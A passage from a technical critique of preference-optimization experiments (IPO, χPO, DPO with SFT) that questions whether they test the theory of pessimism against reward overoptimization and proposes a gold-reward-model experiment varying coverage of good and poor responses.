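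In Ye and colleagues' offline IPO runs, the weakest of the three penalties gave the highest AlpacaEval win rate, 9.4% at a coefficient of 0.1, compared with 6.9% at 0.5 and 6.6% at 1. If weakening the penalty still improves the model, the runs have not reached the range where overoptimization visibly harms the model, so they can't show whether pessimism would prevent that harm.

### The prediction about coverage

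The theory's central claim rests on the distinction between covering good responses and covering poor ones, but neither the χPO experiment nor the DPO-plus-SFT experiment varied the two separately. Liu and colleagues' two sets of models used datasets of different sizes, but they also used different starting models, response sources and values of β.

With a gold reward model, researchers could test the theory directly. They could fix the number of labels on good responses, vary how many poor responses have only a handful of labels, and train both learners on each dataset. The theory predicts that the greedy learner's true reward would fall as the number of sparsely labelled poor responses grows, while the pessimistic learner's would barely change. Removing labels from the good responses instead should hurt both learners. Researchers could also vary the number of comparisons, n, to see whether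 the gap shrinks at the predicted rate of 1/√n. The χPO experiment used only one dataset size.
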